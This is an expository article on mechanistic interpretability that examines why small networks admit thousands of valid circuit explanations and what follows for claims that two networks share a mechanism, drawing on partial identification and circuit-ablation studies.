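# Comparing mechanisms across neural networks when each network has many valid explanations

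## Why a single network admits many mechanistic explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier neurons, and training sets the strengths (weights) of the connections between neurons. Researchers look for an algorithm that describes what all these numbers do and is short enough for a person to follow. Once they have one, they often ask whether another network uses it too, such as a larger model of the same family or a refit, which is a network trained again with the same architecture and data but a different random seed.

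In experiments on networks small enough to search completely, a great many explanations of the same network pass the usual tests, and some of these explanations contradict each other. These results suggest that researchers who compare mechanisms across networks are usually wrong to assume that each network has one mechanism and that they have found it.

### What an explanation consists of

A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The window and wheel features, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit. An *interpretation* is the high-level algorithm that supposedly describes what the circuit computes, here "report a car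 if there are windows above wheels". An *alignment map* is the rule that translates the network's internal states into the variables of the interpretation, for example "wheels are present whenever this neuron's activation exceeds 0.5".

As a smaller example, suppose a network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs A and B is 1. In one candidate interpretation, the network first computes P = A OR B and Q = NOT (A AND B), then returns P AND Q. The network's outputs cannot confirm this interpretation, because every correct algorithm for XOR produces the same outputs.

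An *interchange intervention* tests the candidate by replacing an internal state with the value it takes on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (1, 0), where P is 1, and records the activation of the neuron that the alignment map assigns to P. She then runs the network on a base input, (0, 0), overwrites that neuron with the recorded value and lets the computation continue. In the algorithm, setting P to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1. If the network's output changes in the same way, the neuron has behaved as P should. The four possible inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, and the *interchange intervention accuracy* for P is the fraction of those pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

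These interventions test for *causal abstraction*, a relation in which interventions on the high-level algorithm and on the network have matching effects. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the algorithm as an abstraction of the network under a given alignment when each interchange intervention on the algorithm produces the same output as the aligned intervention on the network. The XOR algorithm above would qualify if all the interventions on P and Q matched. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, likewise treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment, so a different algorithm can qualify under a different alignment.

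### Two routes to an explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, sort the field's methods into two strategies, which they call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

In the circuit-first approach, researchers search for a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. They cannot try every subgraph of a large model, so automated methods use heuristics, such as repeatedly removing the connections that affect the output least. The standard test is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. To interpret each component, researchers typically look at which inputs activate it most strongly.

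Researchers taking the algorithm-first route write down a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for states that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to do this search by gradient descent that also lets one variable spread over several neurons. People still have to propose the candidate algorithms. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which ones to test, and that the Alpaca study tried a handful that its researchers had proposed.

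Either route ends in a set of *admissibility criteria*, which are fixed tests and thresholds such as a circuit error of zero or an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. A network's *explanation set* contains all the explanations of its behaviour that meet these criteria. Interpretability papers are often written as though this set had one member. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases like "the circuit" and "discover the circuit" from six such papers.

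### Counting every explanation of an XOR network

To find out how large the set is, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR perfectly. The network is small enough to search exhaustively by the first route and extensively by the second.

The circuit-first search ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, with everything else removed, and kept those that computed XOR without error. Each surviving circuit was then interpreted layer by layer. Given a reading of a neuron's inputs as 0s and 1s, the search listed every way of dividing the neuron's activations into 0 and 1 that made it a logic gate, and followed all of them, ignoring variants that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. The network contained 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in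 all.

For the algorithm-first route, they tested only two candidate algorithms. They searched for groups of neurons whose states matched each algorithm's intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and found such groups for both. The two algorithms had 159 minimal mappings in total, excluding any mapping contained in a larger one. So the network "implements" two different algorithms in many places, by the strictest test in common use.

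A second XOR network of the same size, for which Méloux and colleagues print examples in full, suggests why there are so many interpretations. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, including 24 for one circuit. In twelve of the 24, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) and its neighbour computes NOR (true only if both are 0). In the other twelve, the two neurons swap roles. The difference starts with the threshold the reader chooses between 0 and 1. The first neuron is a NAND gate if the threshold is −0.003 and a NOR gate if it is 0.321. A neuron whose activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1 and lowest when both are 1 fits either description, and the consistency test does not distinguish between them.

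The algorithm-first search on this second network tested 56 formulas for XOR. Four passed, with twelve mappings in total. In one formula, the step A OR B could be mapped to either of two first-layer neurons, while NOT (A AND B) was mapped to a third. None of the twelve mappings treated the first neuron as a NAND gate. Interchange interventions therefore seem to exclude some readings that consistency alone allows. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the first search used a pruned circuit and the second used the whole network.

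The totals include some explanations that barely differ. Two of the four formulas, `NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)` and `NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))`, are the same expression rewritten by De Morgan's law, with the intermediate values negated. If negating a value counts as mere relabelling, both belong to one *equivalence class*, a group of explanations that count as the same under a stated relation, and the total is lower. But explanations that put the OR step in different neurons would still count separately.

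Preferring simpler explanations does not always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. The same problem arises in an even smaller network that copies its input to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is on. The path through each unit reproduces the behaviour by itself, and neither path can be made smaller. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that when a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, no symmetric preference can choose between them. The paper calls the underlying condition overdetermination, which means that several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

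### How far the result reaches

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on networks with two hidden layers of equal width and found that wider networks had far more explanations. As the width went from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. Larger networks have more places to put an explanation, but the number might not have risen if most of their neurons had been idle. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. These figures exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation.

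The circuit-first counts are lower bounds. In this experiment, the search covered only circuits that exclude more than 30% of the network's components, because enumeration quickly becomes unmanageable. The number of interpretations grows exponentially with circuit size, so the large circuits left out would probably have contributed the most. The search also left out interpretations that assign a logic gate to a group of neurons acting together.

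The simplicity of the task is a more serious limit. A network trained on one Boolean function has far more capacity than it needs, which encourages redundancy. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width 3 on one to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as tasks were added, up to four, but changes beyond that were not statistically significant. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar toy networks, similarly reports that wider hidden layers gave more equivalent circuits and simpler tasks gave more redundant ones. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, so they do not look like an easy remedy.

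There is little sign that the surplus of explanations is a side effect of imperfect training. Stricter training modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed and left the number of mappings per algorithm unchanged. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400.

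Evidence from outside Boolean logic is sparser. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and applied the circuit search to its last few layers, which were narrow enough to enumerate. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Since any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that size alone does not remove the problem, though the layers they counted were as small as those in the XOR experiments. Results from pretrained language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-uniqueness persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports five models in which, under a strict size criterion, exactly one pair of components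 suffices.

It is unclear how the toy results extrapolate to language models. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, which should reduce the number of explanations per task, but it is also much wider than five neurons, which should increase it. Méloux and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to vanish with scale, and that seems fair.

### The universality hypothesis

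Researchers compare networks largely because of *universality*, the conjecture that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features, circuits or algorithms. Olah and colleagues proposed it as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They had seen it in four image-recognition architectures, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. Two different features can be highly correlated, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would be. They therefore argued that a convincing demonstration would have to characterise the features first, show that the same features recur across many models, and then show that the same weight structure connects them in each.

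Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under *strong universality*, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under *weak universality*, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Based on experiments with small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, the paper accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one.

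Both forms refer to "the" features and circuits of a model. If each model has hundreds or thousands of valid explanations, it is no longer obvious what either form predicts.

### What one pick from each network can show

Having many valid explanations is not a problem for a researcher who only wants to steer a single network. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough for its purpose if it lets someone predict or control the network. They also note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This defence is of little use to someone who claims that two networks compute in the same way, because that claim is about the mechanisms themselves, and an explanation's being useful does not determine whether it is the right one to compare.

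If two research groups study identical copies of the first XOR network and each reports one perfect circuit, picked at random from the 85, they have a 1 in 85 chance of reporting the same one. If each also reports an interpretation, picked at random from the 45,543, the chance that they agree falls to about 1 in 45,543. They would almost certainly conclude that the two identical networks use different mechanisms.

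Researchers do not pick explanations at random, and this creates the opposite error, in which networks look more alike than they are. Two groups that use the same search method, with the same rule for which connections to remove first, may find similar circuits partly because of the rule. The algorithm-first approach is even more sensitive to researchers' choices. The XOR network passed the test for both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried. Suppose that a second network also passes for both. Even if two groups run their tests correctly, one that tests only the first algorithm in both networks will report a shared mechanism, while one that finds the first algorithm in one network and the second in the other, and stops there, will report a difference.

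The *Jaccard index* measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of elements they share by the number of distinct elements in the two sets combined (|S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|). If one network has 40 valid explanations, another has 60, and they share 20, then there are 80 distinct explanations and the index is 20/80, or 0.25. A researcher comparing these networks could find an explanation that holds in both or one that holds in only one of them, depending on which they looked for. Whether 0.25 is high or low depends on how much two unrelated networks would overlap under the same tests. It also depends on the criterion for treating explanations of two networks as the same when the networks have different neurons.

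## What it can mean for two networks to share a mechanism

Suppose a researcher has found the full set of valid explanations for each of two networks. "These networks share a mechanism" could mean that the two sets have at least one explanation in common, that they are identical, or something in between. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The two sets can be compared only if their explanations share a vocabulary. An explanation that mentions the third neuron of network 1 cannot belong to E2, because network 2 does not contain that neuron. We therefore assume that the researcher has matched the parts of the two networks and decided which explanations count as the same. We also assume that each set contains at least one explanation, because otherwise two networks that nobody can explain would have equal sets.

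### Five claims about two explanation sets

Two of the claims need more notation. Let d(e, f) be a distance between explanations e and f, such as the number of gates on which two formulas differ, and let δ be the largest distance that still counts as close. Let K1 be the set of parts that appear in every explanation in E1, and K2 the set of parts that appear in every explanation in E2.

| Claim | In symbols | What establishes it | What refutes it |
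|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: at least one explanation holds in both networks | E1 ∩ E2 ≠ ∅ | One explanation that passes in both | A complete list of one set, every member of which fails in the other network |
| Containment: every explanation of network 1 also holds in network 2 | E1 ⊆ E2 | A complete list of E1, every member of which passes in network 2 | One explanation that passes in network 1 and fails in network 2 |
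| Equality: the same explanations hold in both | E1 = E2 | Complete lists of both sets | One explanation that passes in only one network |
| Close counterparts: every explanation in each set has a similar one in the other | For every e in E1 some f in E2 has d(e, f) ≤ δ, and the reverse | Complete lists of both sets | One explanation with nothing within δ of it in the other set |
| Common core: the parts that no explanation omits are the same in both | K1 = K2 ≠ ∅ | Complete lists of both sets | A part that belongs to one core and not the other, or an empty core |

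Equality is the strongest of these. It implies containment in both directions, overlap, and close counterparts for any δ. (The smallest δ for which close counterparts exist is the Hausdorff distance between the sets.) Equality also makes K1 and K2 equal, although both may be empty.

If E1 lies inside E2, the two sets overlap. Each explanation in E1 also has a close counterpart in E2, namely itself, but this is only half of the close-counterparts claim, because E2 may include other explanations that resemble nothing in E1. The containment is reversed for the cores. K2 lies inside K1, because any part shared by every explanation in E2 is also shared by every explanation in E1.

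Overlap implies none of the other four. Suppose network 1 has two valid circuits, {a, b} and {a, c}, and network 2 has {a, b} and {b, d}. They share a circuit, but network 1's core is a and network 2's core is b. A common core doesn't imply overlap either. If one network has circuits {a, b} and {a, c} and the other has {a, d} and {a, e}, both have the core a but they share no circuit. The cores can rule out overlap, however, because a shared explanation must contain everything in both K1 and K2. If any part of K1 never appears in network 2's explanations, the two networks have no explanation in common.

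A researcher who finds one explanation that passes in both networks has therefore established overlap, but none of the other claims in the table. Most of those require complete lists of each network's valid explanations, which researchers can rarely compile. Partial lists can establish overlap if they share an explanation, but they can't rule it out if they don't. Partial lists also tend to make the core look too large, because an explanation that the search missed might not use every part of it.

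### Three networks and more

Let p, q and r be three different formulas for XOR. Suppose the valid explanations are p and q for network A, q and r for network B, and p and r for network C. Each pair of networks shares a formula, but no formula is valid for all three. The claim "all three networks share a mechanism" is then true if it means that each pair shares one, but false if it means that one mechanism is common to all three.

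Even if each pair of three networks shares a valid explanation, all three may have none in common. Error bars differ because they are intervals on a line, and if three such intervals overlap pairwise, some point lies in all three.

Suppose a small language model has the valid explanations {p, q}, a medium one {q, r} and a large one {r, s}. The small and medium models share q, and the medium and large models share r, but the small and large models share none. Sharing an explanation is therefore not transitive, so it cannot sort networks into families the way having the same number of layers can. A researcher who finds a shared explanation for each pair of neighbouring sizes cannot conclude from this that the mechanism persists from the smallest model to the largest. She would have to compare the smallest and largest models directly or find one explanation that is valid at every size.

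Equality, containment and equality of cores are transitive. Close counterparts are transitive only if the tolerance is allowed to grow. If A's explanations lie within δ of B's, and B's within δ of C's, then A's may lie as far as 2δ from C's, provided that d obeys the triangle inequality. Across ten model sizes, the gap between the first and last could reach 9δ.

### What overlap proves when each network has one true mechanism

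Econometricians have a developed theory, called partial identification, of what to conclude from a set of possible answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how a researcher fixes a quantity of interest and some assumptions, then looks for all the values that could have produced the observed data. These values form the identification region. If the region contains only one value, the data and assumptions identify the quantity, in the terminology of *A general theory of identification* (2020). Otherwise, the researcher reports the whole region.

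For example, suppose a pollster asks 100 residents of a town whether they support a new road. Sixty say yes, 20 say no and 20 do not answer. Support among the 100 is somewhere between 60% and 80%. If the pollster assumes that those who did not answer support the road at the same rate as those who did, the answer becomes exactly 75%, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

Suppose that in a second town the region is 85% to 95%. This doesn't overlap the first town's region, so support must differ between the towns. If the second region is instead 70% to 90%, the regions overlap and support may or may not differ. Even if both regions are 60% to 80%, one town could have 62% support and the other 78%, because equal regions mean only that the pollster is equally uncertain about both towns.

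The same reasoning applies to networks if each network's explanation set contains its one true mechanism. If the two sets are disjoint, the mechanisms differ. If the sets overlap, the mechanisms could still differ, even when the sets are equal, unless each set has only one member.

Overlap can be very weak evidence on this view. The sets of 40 and 60 explanations with 20 in common have a Jaccard index of 0.25. If each network's true mechanism were equally likely to be any member of its set, and independent of the other network's, the chance that both networks had the same one would be 20/(40 × 60), or 1 in 120. For two identical sets of four explanations, it would be 1 in 4. Neither assumption is realistic. Refits use the same data and architecture, which could well push them towards the same mechanism. But then the argument that they share a mechanism depends on a belief about training that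 the comparison of sets did not test.

The proof of difference also requires that each set contain the true mechanism. Molinari distinguishes the exact region from an outer region, which contains every possible value and some impossible ones. Outer regions are often easier to compute, and they can still prove a difference, because if two of them are disjoint, so are the exact regions inside them. Disjoint lists don't prove a difference if they leave out valid explanations. The circuit search by Méloux and colleagues omitted large circuits and gates spread over several neurons, so even if it returned disjoint lists for two networks, the networks could still share a mechanism that the search omitted.

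### Whether the set contains one true mechanism

The silent residents in the poll have opinions, even if nobody knows them, but it is much less clear that a network has one true mechanism that the tests have failed to identify.

The best argument that it does is that further experiments often separate explanations that earlier ones could not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals one immediately. Similarly, interchange interventions on the second XOR network seemed to exclude some readings that the consistency test had allowed.

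In a similar case, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations) can read parts of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues recount that when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT's language modelling barely suffered, so the model seemed to make little use of it. Whether a network uses a piece of information looks like a fact about the network, and a researcher who had stopped at the probe would have wrongly concluded that BERT computes with parts of speech. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) states the general point as "Validation is not identification", meaning that an explanation can pass its tests without identifying the cause of the behaviour.

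According to the opposing argument, a network differs from a town because a researcher can inspect every weight and record every activation, so no answers are missing. If two explanations agree with the network under every possible intervention, it is hard to say what further fact would make one true and the other false.

Joshi and colleagues connect this view to structuralism in the philosophy of science, which holds that scientific knowledge concerns relations and invariants, whatever the underlying objects are. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for example, describe the same geometry, and neither is the true system. On this view, the variables in an explanation are like coordinates, and only what stays the same across all valid choices is a property of the network. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart by interacting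 with the model. If those interactions can show only whether a hypothesis passes the admissibility criteria, then a network's whole explanation set is one such class, and two networks with equal sets have the same mechanism in the only sense available.

The structural view is also stricter in one respect. If E1 is {p, q} and E2 is {q, r}, someone who believes in a single true mechanism must leave open whether both networks use q. A structuralist can already say that the networks differ, because each supports an explanation that the other does not, even though both support q.

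Explanatory pluralism, a view from the philosophy of science, is that several explanations of one phenomenon can be correct together because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. It gives us good reason not to worry when one paper describes a network's circuit and another describes the geometry of its activations. It does not resolve the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held both the question and the kind of simplification fixed. It is more helpful for the network that copies its input to two redundant units, where one explanation names the first unit and another names the second. A pluralist can say that both are correct as far as they go, and that the error is to call either of them *the* mechanism.

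Underdetermination occurs when incompatible theories fit all the available evidence. Its importance depends on whether further experiments could separate the theories. If no possible experiment could separate two explanations, the structuralist has the better argument, as with a formula and the same formula with its intermediate values negated. If the explanations only agree on the experiments run so far, the believer in a true mechanism is right to wait for more. Most comparisons between networks are of this second kind. In those cases, equal sets of valid explanations can support the claim that two networks are the same under a named list of tests, but a new test may separate them.

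### Reporting what every explanation agrees on

On either view, a researcher can claim that two networks' mechanisms share a step if every explanation of each network includes it. Suppose every explanation in E1 and E2 includes an OR step. Then the true explanation of each network includes one, and the researcher can say so without knowing which explanations are true. A structuralist would accept the same conclusion because the OR step is invariant across both sets.

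Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, developed this strategy for a related problem, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but their predictions have different explanations. They call the set of all models whose error stays below a tolerance ε the Rashomon set. They report a statement about the importance of input features only if it holds for every model in the set.

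Laberge and colleagues open with an example of five small neural networks trained on data from a known function of four inputs. Swapping the first two inputs leaves the function unchanged, and the fourth has no effect. All five networks fit well. At one chosen data point, the second input has more weight than the first in four of the networks and less in the fifth. Averaging over the networks ranks the second input higher, which is wrong given the symmetry. The fifth network had the second-lowest test error, so there was no good reason to discount it. Laberge and colleagues instead report that the first two inputs both matter more than the third, and do not rank them against each other. They leave out the fourth input because the sign of its effect differs across the networks.

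Laberge and colleagues use this rule for a set of many models, but it also applies to a set of many explanations of one model. They can check agreement across the entire set for some simpler types of model, such as additive regressions and random forests. For neural networks, they checked only five, and a sixth might have disagreed. Likewise, a search may find explanations that all agree, but others it hasn't found might disagree.

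Agreement can also be trivial. In the network with two redundant units, the two minimal circuits share only the input and the output, which any other network for the task would also have. Statements that hold in every explanation may be more informative than shared parts. For example, "the input reaches the output through a single copying unit" is true of both circuits, although they use different units.

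### How the admissibility criteria change the verdict

All five claims depend on the criteria that decide which explanations get into the sets. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer one of the more explicit versions. They divide the network into successive components and the interpretation into the same number of steps, then make four comparisons:

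- whether the interpretation's intermediate values match the network's after each step, when both start from the input;
- whether each step matches its component when it starts from the network's own preceding state;
- whether the network's output stays the same when the interpretation replaces everything up to a given component;
- whether the output stays the same when the interpretation replaces that component alone.

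Each comparison must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. Any interpretation that passes with ε = 0.02 also passes with ε = 0.05, so raising ε can add interpretations to an explanation set but never remove them.

An interpretation's error rate in a network is the smallest ε at which it passes. Suppose three interpretations have the following error rates in two networks.

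| Interpretation | Error in network 1 | Error in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1% | 6% |
| q | 4% | 3% |
| r | 8% | 1% |

With a tolerance of 2%, E1 is {p} and E2 is {r}, so the networks share no explanation. With 5%, the sets are {p, q} and {q, r}, which overlap. With 10%, both sets are {p, q, r}, and the same two networks look identical. A loose enough tolerance would admit every candidate to both sets and make any two networks look the same.

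Loosening the criteria can therefore create overlap but never remove it, whereas it can either create or remove equality. For example, two networks that both have the set {p} under a strict tolerance may have {p, q} and {p, r} under a looser one, so their sets still overlap but are no longer equal. The core can shrink but not grow as explanations are added. Laberge and colleagues show the corresponding effect in their setting, where the share of statements that survive never rises as the tolerance for error grows.

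Stricter criteria for valid explanations give more definite answers, but the criteria need to be justified. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A preference for simple explanations is the most tempting way to narrow a set of valid explanations, and it can by itself decide whether two networks match. Suppose one network's valid explanations are {p, q} and the other's are {q, r}. If q is the simplest of the three, keeping only the simplest explanation for each network leaves q for both, so they match. If q is the most complex, the same rule leaves p for one and r for the other, so they differ. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief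 that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He argues that scientists could report what follows under each hypothesis the evidence allows, instead of following the usual advice to choose one.

A researcher can at least avoid choosing the threshold after seeing which verdict it gives. It would help to follow the approach described in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (2022), which starts from plausible assumptions and accepts whatever set of answers they produce, instead of aiming for a single answer. A researcher can also report the verdict at many thresholds, as *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) does for an assumption of statistical independence. A parameter c controls how far the data may depart from independence. As c rises from zero, the set of possible answers grows until it reaches the set obtained without the assumption. A reader can then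 see how strong an independence assumption each conclusion needs. For two networks, the equivalent would be a plot of overlap against ε. To pick one tolerance for a model of house prices, Laberge and colleagues looked for a point on such a curve where a slightly looser choice would not overturn their statements, and that rule seems sensible here too.

### Stating which claim the evidence supports

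Joshi and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to specify three things, because the same words can describe very different findings. The *estimand* is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of alternatives that the evidence does not distinguish. For example, if replacing some activations changes a behaviour, that shows the intervention is sufficient to change it. Researchers often then call those components "the" mechanism, which also implies that they are necessary and that no alternative exists.

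Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the reported evidence supports. The figure depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, but many authors may have meant less by it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

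Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims follow from the experiments. They chose the ten deliberately, so the result doesn't estimate how common such sections are across the field. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the papers contain. Lin and Liu propose that authors list their assumptions, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

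To claim that two networks share a mechanism, a researcher needs to specify the estimand, the intervention class and which explanations count as the same for each network, and then state what kind of sharing she is claiming. For two XOR networks, the estimand could be the set of formulas that reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 in each network. The interventions would replace hidden activations with values recorded on any of the four inputs. Formulas would count as the same if they differ only in negated intermediate values or in their location in the network. If she finds a formula that reaches this accuracy in both networks, she can write "at least one formula for XOR passes these interventions in both networks". To write "the two networks use the same formula", she would also have to show that no other formula passes in either network, or justify ruling the others out.

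## Collecting each network's explanations under the same rules

Two networks can seem to have different explanations because a researcher collected the explanations differently. To compare the networks fairly, she needs to use the same task, inputs and search effort for both, replace the activity outside each circuit in the same way, require the same score, and divide both networks into the same kind of parts. Even then, repeating the search on a single network could change her list of explanations. She needs to know by how much, because a difference between two networks means little if it is no larger than that.

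### Using the same inputs and the same threshold

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author preprint, tested three language models on 20 questions that each require two facts. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly and confidently enough, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This usually switched the model's preference from Scar to Simba, whereas overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

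The whole group was rarely needed to switch the answer. The smallest subset that switched it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

These figures cover different questions because each model answered a different set correctly. On the seven questions that all three models could answer, the counts are one for Qwen, four for Llama and five for Gemma, so the gap remains. But Qwen also preferred the correct answer by a wider margin, so an intervention has to do more to switch its answer. Across the three models, disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 (measured in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), but in only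 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, requiring a switched answer is a harder test for a more confident network, even when the rule is the same. The counts also depend on the exact rule. When Yavuz stopped counting ties as switches, Qwen's count fell from four questions to three.

All these subsets come from 12 preselected neurons, and Qwen may have other groups elsewhere that work just as well. Yavuz also identified the disjoint pairs by the margin alone, without checking what text the model would then write.

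### Replacing the rest of the network in the same way

To test a circuit, a researcher has to replace the signals from outside it with activations recorded on another input (resampling), average activations over many inputs (mean ablation) or zeros (zero ablation).

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found that zero-ablating 12 neurons cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals (resampling) had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the neurons seem to be necessary without carrying information specific to each question. A researcher who used zero ablation on one copy of this model and resampling on an identical copy would conclude that only the first relies on these neurons.

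The choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took circuits that other researchers had identified and swapped some of their components for ones outside the circuit, which gave them many circuits of equal size to compare in pairs. They scored each circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely its output probabilities match the full network's. They also measured how well each circuit behaved on new prompts, always using resampling for this measurement. On the Greater-Than task, where the model completes a span of years with a later year, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaved worse in 4.4% of pairs when they measured faithfulness under resampling. When they measured faithfulness under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit behaved worse in 53.4% of pairs, and its behaviour was worse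 by 25.5 percentage points on average.

Geng and colleagues treat these reversals as failures of the faithfulness score. But they judged behaviour under resampling, which gave resampling an advantage, so the figures do not establish that zero ablation is the worse method. They show that two standard ablations can give opposite rankings of two circuits in around half of cases. There is also no fixed correction. When they compared the original circuit with its altered versions on a task about identifying indirect objects, this time mean ablation produced far more reversals (33.9%) than zero ablation (3.9%). A researcher therefore cannot use one ablation on one network, another on the other, and adjust for the difference afterwards.

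### Separating repeat searches, new data and retraining

A search with random steps can return different circuits even from the same network and the same data, and a different sample of prompts can change which connections seem to matter. So if a researcher extracts one circuit from each of two refits and finds that the circuits share only half their connections, she can't conclude from this alone that the refits learned different mechanisms.

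To separate these possibilities, she can repeat the search on one network with the same data, then with new data, and finally compare retrained networks. Suppose the circuits overlap by 0.9 when she only repeats the search, 0.6 when she also changes the data, and 0.55 when she also retrains the network. Most of the disagreement then comes from changing the data, and retraining adds little.

The circuit a method finds can depend heavily on the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP-IG, a widely used method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output. It averages these estimates over the prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Researchers want to know a connection's average effect over all prompts of a given kind, but they have only a sample. To see how much the sample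 matters, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing from the original with replacement, and reran the method on each. They report that the circuits varied substantially in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits also changed when they paraphrased the prompts or altered the method's settings.

The approximation causes only part of the variation. Even when calculated exactly, each connection's effect in GPT-2 small varied widely between prompts of the same kind. The final cut-off can then turn small errors into different circuits. If two connections score 0.51 and 0.50 and there is room for only one, slightly different prompts can change which one is kept.

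All this variation arises within a single trained network, so a researcher who compares one circuit from each of two refits will measure it together with any effect of retraining.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the task stays the same and only the words differ. In their task, a model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then sees the first five again and has to supply the word that followed them. They made four versions of the task, each using words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a control version that mixed the bands. For each version, they drew three datasets and used each one to extract a circuit. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

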